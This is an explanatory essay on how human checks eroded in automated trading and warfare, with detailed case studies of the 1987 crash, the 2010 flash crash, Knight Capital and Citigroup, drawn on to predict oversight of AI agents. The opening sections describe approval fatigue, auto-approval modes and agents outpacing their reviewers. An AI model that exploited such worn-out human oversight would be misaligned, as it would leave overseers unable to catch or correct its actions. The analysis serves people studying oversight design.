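# How people left the loop in trading, drone warfare and cyber operations, and what this predicts for AI agents

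## What it means for a person to be in the loop

A person is "in the loop" of an automated system when the system cannot act until that person approves the action. People used to make most decisions in stock trading, drone warfare and cyber operations one at a time, but over several decades they gradually handed many of them to machines. The same handover is now under way with AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to run code, send messages, buy things or take other actions. Lawmakers, armed forces and software companies often present keeping a human in the loop as the safeguard.

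A programmer might work with an AI agent that asks for her approval before it acts. At nine in the morning, the agent asks to delete a folder. She opens it, sees last month's test files, and approves. By late afternoon she has answered a thousand requests, nearly all of them harmless, and when the agent asks to delete another folder, she approves without opening it. For both deletions, the log records a request, a name, a time and an approval, so it doesn't show that she checked only the first folder.

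*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and counts the user's own review as a contributing factor in 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those. Some users switch on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

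Two measures distinguish the morning's approval from the afternoon's. The approval rate is the share of requests that human reviewers accept. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or machine, refuses. Suppose that five of the thousand requests are dangerous and that the programmer refuses five in all. Her approval rate is 99.5% whether she refused the five dangerous requests, for a catch rate of 100%, or five harmless ones, for a catch rate of zero. Her employer can calculate the approval rate from the log, but measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the surest way to know is to plant some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers this way, with wrong proposals that the tester blocks before they take effect. It also points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent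 has more autonomy than the firm's policy states.

### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase is old in control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The threefold version owes much to the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that fire without any human input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the same terms for AI in general. Stated for any machine:

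- In the loop: the machine cannot act until a person approves the action.
- On the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: the machine acts, and no person can step in before the effect.

Which of these terms applies depends on which process the loop refers to. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because they steer and set the speed, but on the loop if the process is keeping the distance, because they only watch. He also cites two authorities who disagree about how much human involvement is enough. James Baker, in a book on AI and national security, holds that a human is always in the loop, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO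 secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

Official terms have not settled what it means for a person to be in the loop. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), notes that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor. As late as July 2026, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

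A more serious problem is that the labels set no minimum for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop. DiNapoli gives the real example of C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics consider the operator out of the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is slight enough.

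Putting a person closer to the action doesn't always make a system safer, either. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how the flight computer sets an F/A-18's angle during takeoff from an aircraft carrier. A pilot who corrects the angle by hand makes a crash more likely, so the Navy instructs pilots in its manual to stay out of the loop and watch closely. Kahn thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security.

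Legislators nonetheless keep trying to require a human in the loop. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a series of such bills in US states, including a Washington State law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. The effect of such a law depends on the physician's role. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a human may play beside an algorithm, including correcting errors, taking the blame and preserving a job. They want regulators to treat the person and the machine as one system rather than add a human carelessly.

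### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the argument over weapons. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) gives a nine-step version and says that staying in the loop or leaving it "is not a binary choice". His steps are easiest to follow with a routine office task, such as paying suppliers' bills.

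| Level | The computer's part | In the office | The clerk's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | The clerk does everything | Does the work |
| 2 | Suggests many options | Software lists possible payment dates | Does the work |
| 3 | Ranks the options | Software puts the cheapest dates first | Does the work |
| 4 | Recommends one | Software proposes one schedule | Does the work |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Software pays once the clerk clicks yes | In the loop |
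| 6 | Acts unless the human objects in time | Software pays at noon unless the clerk stops it | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Software pays and emails the clerk | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Software pays and keeps a log | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the human | Software pays and tells nobody | Out of the loop |

The entries in the last column can change with the number of payments and the time available to stop them. At level 6, a clerk can check twenty payments in a morning, but a clerk with two thousand is effectively out of the loop. At level 7, if the bank holds each payment for a day, a clerk who reads the email can still stop the money and is therefore on the loop.

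A single ladder also assigns one level of automation to the whole task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets each have its own level. The office's software might gather the bills and work out what is due by itself, let the clerk decide what to pay, and then make the payments. She still makes the decision, but she bases it on what the software shows her. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports this in military intelligence work, where decision-support systems narrowed the options before any human began reviewing them.

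### Six kinds of check

A check is any point at which a person can question an action, or a person or a rule can delay, block or undo it. The levels of automation mainly describe two checks, approval and the chance to object. Trading firms, air forces and offices that pay bills have other checks too.

A person can be in the loop by choosing the goal or target. For example, someone may decide which suppliers a firm deals with and how much it may spend, but have no say in any single payment. This check tends to last longer than the others. Annett and Giordano observe that as autonomy rises, human judgment moves from the moment of action to design and policy.

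*Approving the action.* A manager signs each payment before it goes out.

When people do the work, their time and labour limit how much harm can be done. A clerk who enters sixty payments a day can make at most sixty wrong ones that day. Work that needs many people also needs their consent. Human Rights Watch argues that a dictator who wants to crush his own people has to fear that his troops will turn on him, but would not have to fear this from robots.

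A person with *the power to interrupt* can halt the payments midway, perhaps with a kill switch, which stops an automated system at once. But Sheridan warns that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, in some cases much longer than the designers expected. If the software sends ten payments a second and the manager needs three minutes to understand the problem, 1,800 payments will have gone out before she uses the switch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore proposes that evaluators measure how long a person takes to regain competent control and record what the agent does in the meantime.

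*Review afterwards.* An auditor compares the payments with the bills. This check undoes a mistake only if the firm can recover the money. Otherwise, the auditor can at most prevent the next mistake.

A person in the loop can be someone who is answerable for the outcome. A named person who will have to explain a bad payment is more careful beforehand. Human Rights Watch doubts that this kind of accountability could work for fully autonomous weapons, because it would be hard, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable.

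Blame can also fall on a person who had little power to prevent the harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

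### Designed and incidental checks

Some of these checks are designed, such as the firm's rule that any payment above $10,000 needs a second signature. Others are incidental, such as the clerk's typing speed. Nobody put incidental checks there on purpose. They exist because human work is slow, expensive or dependent on other people's cooperation. Both kinds restrain bad payments, and on some days the typing speed may restrain more of them than the signature rule does.

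A second-signature requirement for payments is a written rule with someone in charge of it, and anyone who wants to drop it has to change the rule. Typing speed also limits how many wrong payments a firm can make in a day, but it appears in the firm's books only as a cost. When the firm buys payment software, the proposal lists the hours it will save but doesn't mention removing this limit, because nobody ever wrote the limit down. An incidental check like this can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to remove it or being able to say later when it went.

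Annett and Giordano make a similar point about military command. They say that friction used to force pause, reflection and accountability, and that AI reduces it. People can deliberately restore friction, and Crootof and colleagues include slowing an algorithm down among their nine roles for a human in the loop. A delay that someone adds for that purpose is a designed check, even if it lasts only as long as the accidental one did.

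Most approval steps are partly designed and partly incidental. A manager's signature is designed, while the four minutes she spends finding and reading the form are incidental. If the firm replaces the form with a button, it removes those four minutes without changing the wording of its rule on signatures.

### Three ways to lose a check

People can remove a check openly. For example, a firm decides at a meeting that payments under $500 no longer need a signature, and the minutes record an objection and the final decision.

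A check can also remain formally in place but stop working. The manager used to sign twenty payments a day and now has four hundred in her queue. She still signs them all, partly because of the volume and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told a US government consultation that users who grow accustomed to confirmation prompts start approving without scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that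 it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

In the remaining case, a check that nobody listed disappears along with the human labour that supplied it. When the clerk leaves, the limit of sixty payments a day disappears, and so does the chance that she would have found a bill odd and put it aside.

One kind of loss can lead to another. A user who switches an agent to automatic approval openly removes a check, but often after hundreds of prompts, when they have already mostly stopped checking. The kind of loss also determines where to look for evidence. Open removals show up in rules and announcements, and worn-out approvals show up in tests and in how long reviewers take. For unlisted checks, the only evidence may come from comparing descriptions of the old work and the new.

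### Why stock trading belongs in the comparison

Trading is the best documented of the three handovers, though unlike air strikes and computer break-ins, its purpose is not to harm anyone. Exchanges keep timed records of orders, regulators can demand them, and investigators publish their findings after a serious failure. Armed forces classify much of the equivalent material, and people who break into computers try to leave no records. DiNapoli cites the law professor Ashley Deeks on the "double black box" that results when a secretive government uses an opaque algorithm.

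Trading is also the field where people rebuilt checks after losing them, so it offers evidence about how to restore them. That evidence may not carry over easily to other fields, because a trading firm whose software malfunctions can lose its own money within the hour and so has a reason to limit that software, while most of the loss from an air strike or a computer break-in falls on someone else.

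## Stock trading, from the exchange floor to the crash of May 2010

In the 1970s, trading in each stock on the New York Stock Exchange centred on one dealer, the specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the floor. The exchange gave the specialist the right to make the market in that stock. In return, the specialist had to keep the market "orderly" by buying and selling from inventory (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

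Specialists did more than match buyers with sellers. Suppose a broker had 50,000 shares to sell and the last trade was at $40, but the waiting bids ran out at $39 and resumed at $31. A computer that only matches orders would fill the bids down to $39 and sell the rest at $31. A specialist could buy some of the shares at $38.50, ask nearby brokers whether any customer wanted the stock, or get a floor official's permission to stop trading until buyers turned up. The duty to trade and the power to stop trading were designed as checks, and the minute or two these steps took also served as a check, though nobody had planned it that way.

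Investors paid for this service, and specialists did not always provide it honestly. Specialists saw customers' orders before anyone else. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had profited at their customers' expense.

### Order routing and program trading

In 1976 the exchange began sending small orders to the specialist electronically, through Designated Order Turnaround, or DOT. Until then a floor broker had carried each order to the specialist's post. The broker also looked at the crowd on the way, and with a large order might sell a third, wait, and telephone the customer before selling the rest. DOT took over more and more orders from brokers, though the specialist still set the price.

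DOT also made it practical to trade hundreds of stocks at once. From 1982 investors could buy and sell futures on the S&P 500, contracts whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies. When the prices of the futures and the shares diverged, index arbitrageurs bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other, and a computer sent the long list of stock orders. This practice, called program trading, displaced traders who had looked at each company before selling its shares. The task force observed that users of index futures treated the stock market as a single commodity rather than a collection of individual stocks.

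### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance went further by using a rule to determine whether to sell at all. The finance professor Hayne Leland had the idea in 1976, after his brother remarked that pension funds had sold their shares in the slump of 1973–74 and then missed the recovery. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts this in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). The inventors of portfolio insurance saw it as protection that would let cautious funds stay in the market.

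The rule was to sell stocks or index futures as the market fell and buy them back as it rose, so that a fund had less at stake the further prices dropped. This can work for one fund, but in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the task force's staff recalls that $60–90 billion in assets was under such rules by October 1987, and blames the technique's vendors for selling it to too many investors.

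In a hypothetical example, the insured funds together sell $2 billion of stock for every 1% the market falls. If bad news pushes the market down 4%, they sell $8 billion, which lowers prices further and makes them sell again. Each sale lowers prices more when there are fewer buyers.

| Round | Price fall if $4 billion of sales moves it 1% | Funds then sell | Price fall if $2 billion of sales moves it 1% | Funds then sell |
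|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $8 billion | 4% | $8 billion |
| 2 | 2% | $4 billion | 4% | $8 billion |
| 3 | 1% | $2 billion | 4% | $8 billion |
| 4 | 0.5% | $1 billion | 4% | $8 billion |

With plenty of buyers, each round of selling is smaller than the last, and the total fall approaches 8%, twice what the news alone would have caused. With half as many buyers, the rounds don't shrink, and prices keep falling until the funds have nothing left to sell or somebody overrides the rule.

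The decline began on Wednesday 14 October 1987, after a bad trade figure and a bill to end tax benefits for takeovers. Between 12:15 and 1:15 that afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 45 points. According to the task force, portfolio insurers caused most of that fall by selling futures in Chicago. Arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold $300 million of shares in New York, almost a quarter of the hour's volume. On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929.

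The task force, usually called the Brady commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. It also blamed other institutions that sold because they expected more such selling. On the Monday, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Only 3% of all publicly traded shares changed hands during the decline, yet American stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. The commission traced this to an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed it could sell quickly, and pension funds had even bought more shares in 1987 because they considered themselves insured. The investor George Soros (1988) similarly argued, in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, that too much liquidity, or the illusion of it, does harm because it encourages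 people to follow the trend.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures, examined the same days and disputed the feedback explanation. Its final report (CFTC 1988) attributed the fall in prices to a general drop in what investors thought stocks were worth, and held that the interplay of insurance and arbitrage explained at most a brief, limited realignment. Markets in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance fell too. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who later modelled several crashes, come closer to Brady. Given the amount of selling, their model predicts a fall consistent with the one that occurred.

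Specialists stayed at their posts throughout, still bound by their duty, but could not keep prices from lurching. A dealer who must buy can do so only until the money runs out, and the Brady commission questioned whether specialists had enough capital. It therefore recommended circuit breakers, which are price limits and trading halts, that would apply to stocks and futures together. In October 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop all trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The New York exchange also restricted index arbitrage on days of large price moves, a rule it dropped in 2007. The market-wide halt was first triggered on 27 October 1997. The exchanges then switched from point thresholds to percentage falls, starting at 10%.

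### Exchanges without a floor

The 1987 crash also sped up automation. During the crash, many dealers in off-exchange stocks had stopped answering their telephones, and from 1988 Nasdaq dealers had to honour small orders that arrived through an electronic system. Some traders made a living by using it to trade against dealers who were slow to change their prices. Programmers and traders from that world built Island, which opened in 1996 and matched orders by computer, without a dealer. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), MacKenzie portrays them as outsiders who wanted ordinary traders to have the access that dealers had kept for themselves. By his account, many Chicago traders who shouted futures orders in a pit saw screens as a threat to their living and resisted them for years.

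The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced a small, fully electronic S&P 500 future, the E-mini, in 1997. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a market in which a computer ranks orders by price and then by time of arrival, traders can't see each other's identities, and no firm has a duty to make a market. A pit trader could see who was selling and whether they looked desperate, but a trader watching a screen can't tell a forced sale from a considered one.

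The New York Stock Exchange held out longest against automation. But under Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, traders had to respect a better price on another exchange only if it was available automatically. Quotes that a human had to confirm lost this protection. Between late 2006 and early 2007 the exchange therefore introduced its "hybrid market", in which computers executed most orders immediately. Hendershott and Moulton (2011) found in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* that this cut the time to execute an order from ten seconds to less than one. Specialists had been able to look at an order in those ten seconds, but afterwards they were on the loop at best. The exchange still handed trading in a stock briefly back to the floor when certain thresholds were reached. In 2008 it replaced specialists with "designated market makers",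 who had lighter duties.

High-frequency trading firms took over much of the specialists' role. Their computers buy and sell all day and hold little at any moment, much as specialists did, but most of the firms had no duty to stay in the market. By 2009, they accounted for half or more of American share trading, according to common estimates. MacKenzie's interviewees distinguish "making", posting prices for others to accept, from "taking", quickly accepting prices that others have posted. Many regard only making as a service.

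### What investors gained

Investors had good reasons to welcome all this. According to the SEC, the average time to fill a small order on the New York exchange fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. The fund manager Vanguard told the SEC in 2010 that most studies it had seen found that trading costs had fallen by between 35% and more than 60% over ten years. Part of the saving came from a change in the rules. Most share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar until 1997, and in cents from 2001. At the narrowest possible gap between buying and selling prices, this reduced the amount an investor lost to the dealer by buying and later selling 1,000 shares from $125 to $10.

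Hendershott and Moulton found that the hybrid market made prices more accurate but slightly widened the gap between buying and selling prices, because fast traders with better information could more easily take advantage of whoever had posted a price. Over the whole period the savings were still large, and both pension funds and small savers benefited every day. But there was also the risk of a rare kind of failure that nobody had yet seen at full scale.

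### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because they feared that Greece would default. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC later reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold the contracts.

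This rule created its own feedback, because the program sold faster as volume rose. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sold 900 in the next, and at 50,000 it sold 4,500. High volume normally suggests that buyers are available, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average, a level at which a 9% rule would sell ten times as fast as usual.

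The company had sold on this scale before, and according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in the earlier trade and about 20 minutes on 6 May, according to the joint report. The slower sale had given a person time to notice how the market was reacting. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade* (2010), a column in the trade press, criticised the company for entrusting so large an order to a fire-and-forget algorithm.

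High-frequency traders and others bought at first. As in 1987, arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At that moment Stop Logic, a safeguard in the Chicago exchange's software, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when the next trades would push the price beyond a set range, which is six index points for the E-mini. During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but none could execute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the sell program kept running until 2:51. An advisory committee to the two regulators later judged that the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash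 Crash* records the committee's warning that five seconds might be too short if important news arrived. There was no such news on 6 May, and machines could fill the gap in the order book within seconds.

No such pause covered all stocks, and the worst of the disruption there came after 2:45. Many trading firms' automated systems had stopped automatically because prices had moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms resumed with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and some withdrew altogether. Investors' orders to sell at any price kept arriving, and computers matched them with whatever bids remained. Often these were "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth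 about $40 that day, sold for a cent, and some shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000.

By 3:08 most prices had recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges cancelled them that evening. Many of the trades came from small investors with standing orders to sell if a price fell too far. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because a 50% drop was too small for the trade to be cancelled.

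### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, by account, for 6 May and the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up a position. They called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". The 16 accounted for 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could have absorbed only around a twentieth of the sell order.

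The economists then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices changed on the three earlier days, and tested whether the same relationship held during the fall. It held for the 16 fast accounts but changed for the slower group. Shortly before the pause, the fast accounts sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier, and the price dropped further. The slower group kept its contracts until trading resumed. The fast accounts also did a lot of what MacKenzie's interviewees call taking. On the earlier days they made 34% of the purchases at posted selling prices, but 58% of the last hundred contracts bought before the price rose.

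So the high-frequency traders stayed in the futures market and traded much as they had on Monday, in conditions where an old-style specialist would have had a duty to act differently. How much harm this did is less clear, and the economists' wording changed over the years. The first version, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), held that these firms could not have prevented the fall without changing their strategies. The next version (2011) concluded that the firms hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the final version, the economists say only that the firms' trading pattern did not change, and decline to infer causes from it.

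### How much blame the sell program deserves

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that many traders doubted one order could do so much. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's program was an unlikely cause because it only posted offers and waited, and never sold at the prices buyers were already bidding. But when the economists Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades, they found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), they also suggest that arbitrage between the futures and the stock market broke down, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in Chicago alone.

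In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with misleading other traders about supply by placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on 6 May. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing and wire fraud. Economists still disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash.

The quantities support a middle view. According to FOW, investors who were reducing their positions between 2:32 and 2:45 sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were less than half of the selling, but more than the gap of about 30,000 between sales and purchases. Without the program, the market would probably have had a more ordinary bad afternoon.

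### Nobody had to hesitate

Each participant's conduct that afternoon was defensible by itself. The fund company was hedging, its program followed its instructions, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the firms that stopped trading were being careful. But no participant was obliged to pause when a $40 share was about to sell for a cent and then offer a sensible price for it. A specialist on the exchange floor used to do both. In 2010 the firms that hesitated left the market, while the machines kept matching the remaining orders.

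No one had voted to abolish this check. Exchanges, regulators and investors had argued openly about speed, cost, fairness and the specialists' privileges, and rule changes did lighten the specialists' duties. But they had treated the ten seconds in which somebody might look twice mainly as a delay, and the E-mini had never had a specialist to remove. Kyle and Obizhaeva offer some evidence that slower trading had helped to limit crashes. The flash crash of 2010, and a brief crash a few days after the main one of October 1987, were somewhat deeper than their model predicts, perhaps because the selling was too rapid. The crash of 1929 was somewhat shallower than predicted, perhaps because people sold more slowly then. Three crashes are too few to establish much, and Kyle and Obizhaeva also suggest that markets may have been more resilient in 1929.

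The market-wide trading pause designed after the 1987 crash was not triggered. The Dow fell about 9% at its worst, short of the 10% required, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. The New York exchange's own thresholds slowed trading in many stocks, but other exchanges were free to keep trading them.

### Pauses for single stocks

Regulators responded within weeks. On 20 May, while the investigation was still under way, the chairman of the SEC told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks. Under the rule that took effect in June, at first for S&P 500 stocks, every exchange had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes and told brokers to put controls on the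 orders they send to market. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the single-stock pauses with moving price bands that block trades outside them, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7%.

The market-wide pause stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed each time. The single-stock version has worked less smoothly. On 24 August 2015 it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share). With so many stocks halted, dealers struggled to value the funds, and some held back from trading them. A pause gives people time to look at a price, but unlike the specialist's duty, it doesn't require anyone to trade when it ends.

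## Knight Capital and Citigroup: controls that failed and controls put back

A trading pause takes effect at the exchange, after orders have moved the price. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders before they leave the firm. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers and dealers that send orders straight to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders whose price or size looks wrong, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The firm must describe these controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

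The rule took effect in July 2011. A year later Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on orders that nobody meant to send. Knight had people watching, but no automatic limit at the point where the software failed. Ten years after that, a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. A person approved the order, but fixed limits stopped most of it.

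### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep buying after it had filled the parent order, for example after purchases of 60 and 40 shares had filled an order for 100.

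On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight's code for the programme was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

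The first sign of trouble was 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight's staff, starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began. The emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders to fill 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at prices that Knight's mistake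 had distorted.

People at Knight were on the loop throughout. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, in an account that held trades the system could not match to any customer's order. But their risk-monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades in it came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

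The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, a working limit would have stopped the router within the first second, and a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped it in under a minute and a half.

A trader filling 212 orders by hand would have stopped when each one was filled, without being told to. Knight's software needed a counter to stop it, and the programmers who moved that counter in 2005 do not seem to have realised they were removing a check.

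Knight believed that it complied with the market access rule. Before the rule took effect, its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In the summer of 2012, the written description of controls that the rule required was still incomplete and in places inaccurate. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices, and it had fixed that fault without looking for similar ones. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that it complied. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him noticed the mistake.

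Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises Britain's markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of its banks, both investigated the mistake that followed. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field, so the software created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700.

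The trader did check the size. But a data feed was down, so the software set the price of the index to minus one. The field the trader looked at multiplied quantity by price and showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were "hard blocks", which no trader could override, and the rest were "soft blocks", which a trader could. One of the soft blocks applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed no value for the basket. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without reading the list, which the software allowed. The trader then clicked "OK"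 in a last box to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's mistake created them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
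| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

So hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped about 93% of the basket by value. The person whose approval the system required didn't stop any of it at the time. Judging by the alerts, a limit on how fast the system could send messages caused most of the suspensions.

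The trading algorithm also helped, because the trader had set it to spread the sale over the whole day. This is an ordinary way to get a good price, and here it meant that only $1.4 billion had been sold after 14 minutes. A faster algorithm could have executed far more of the unsuspended orders in that time.

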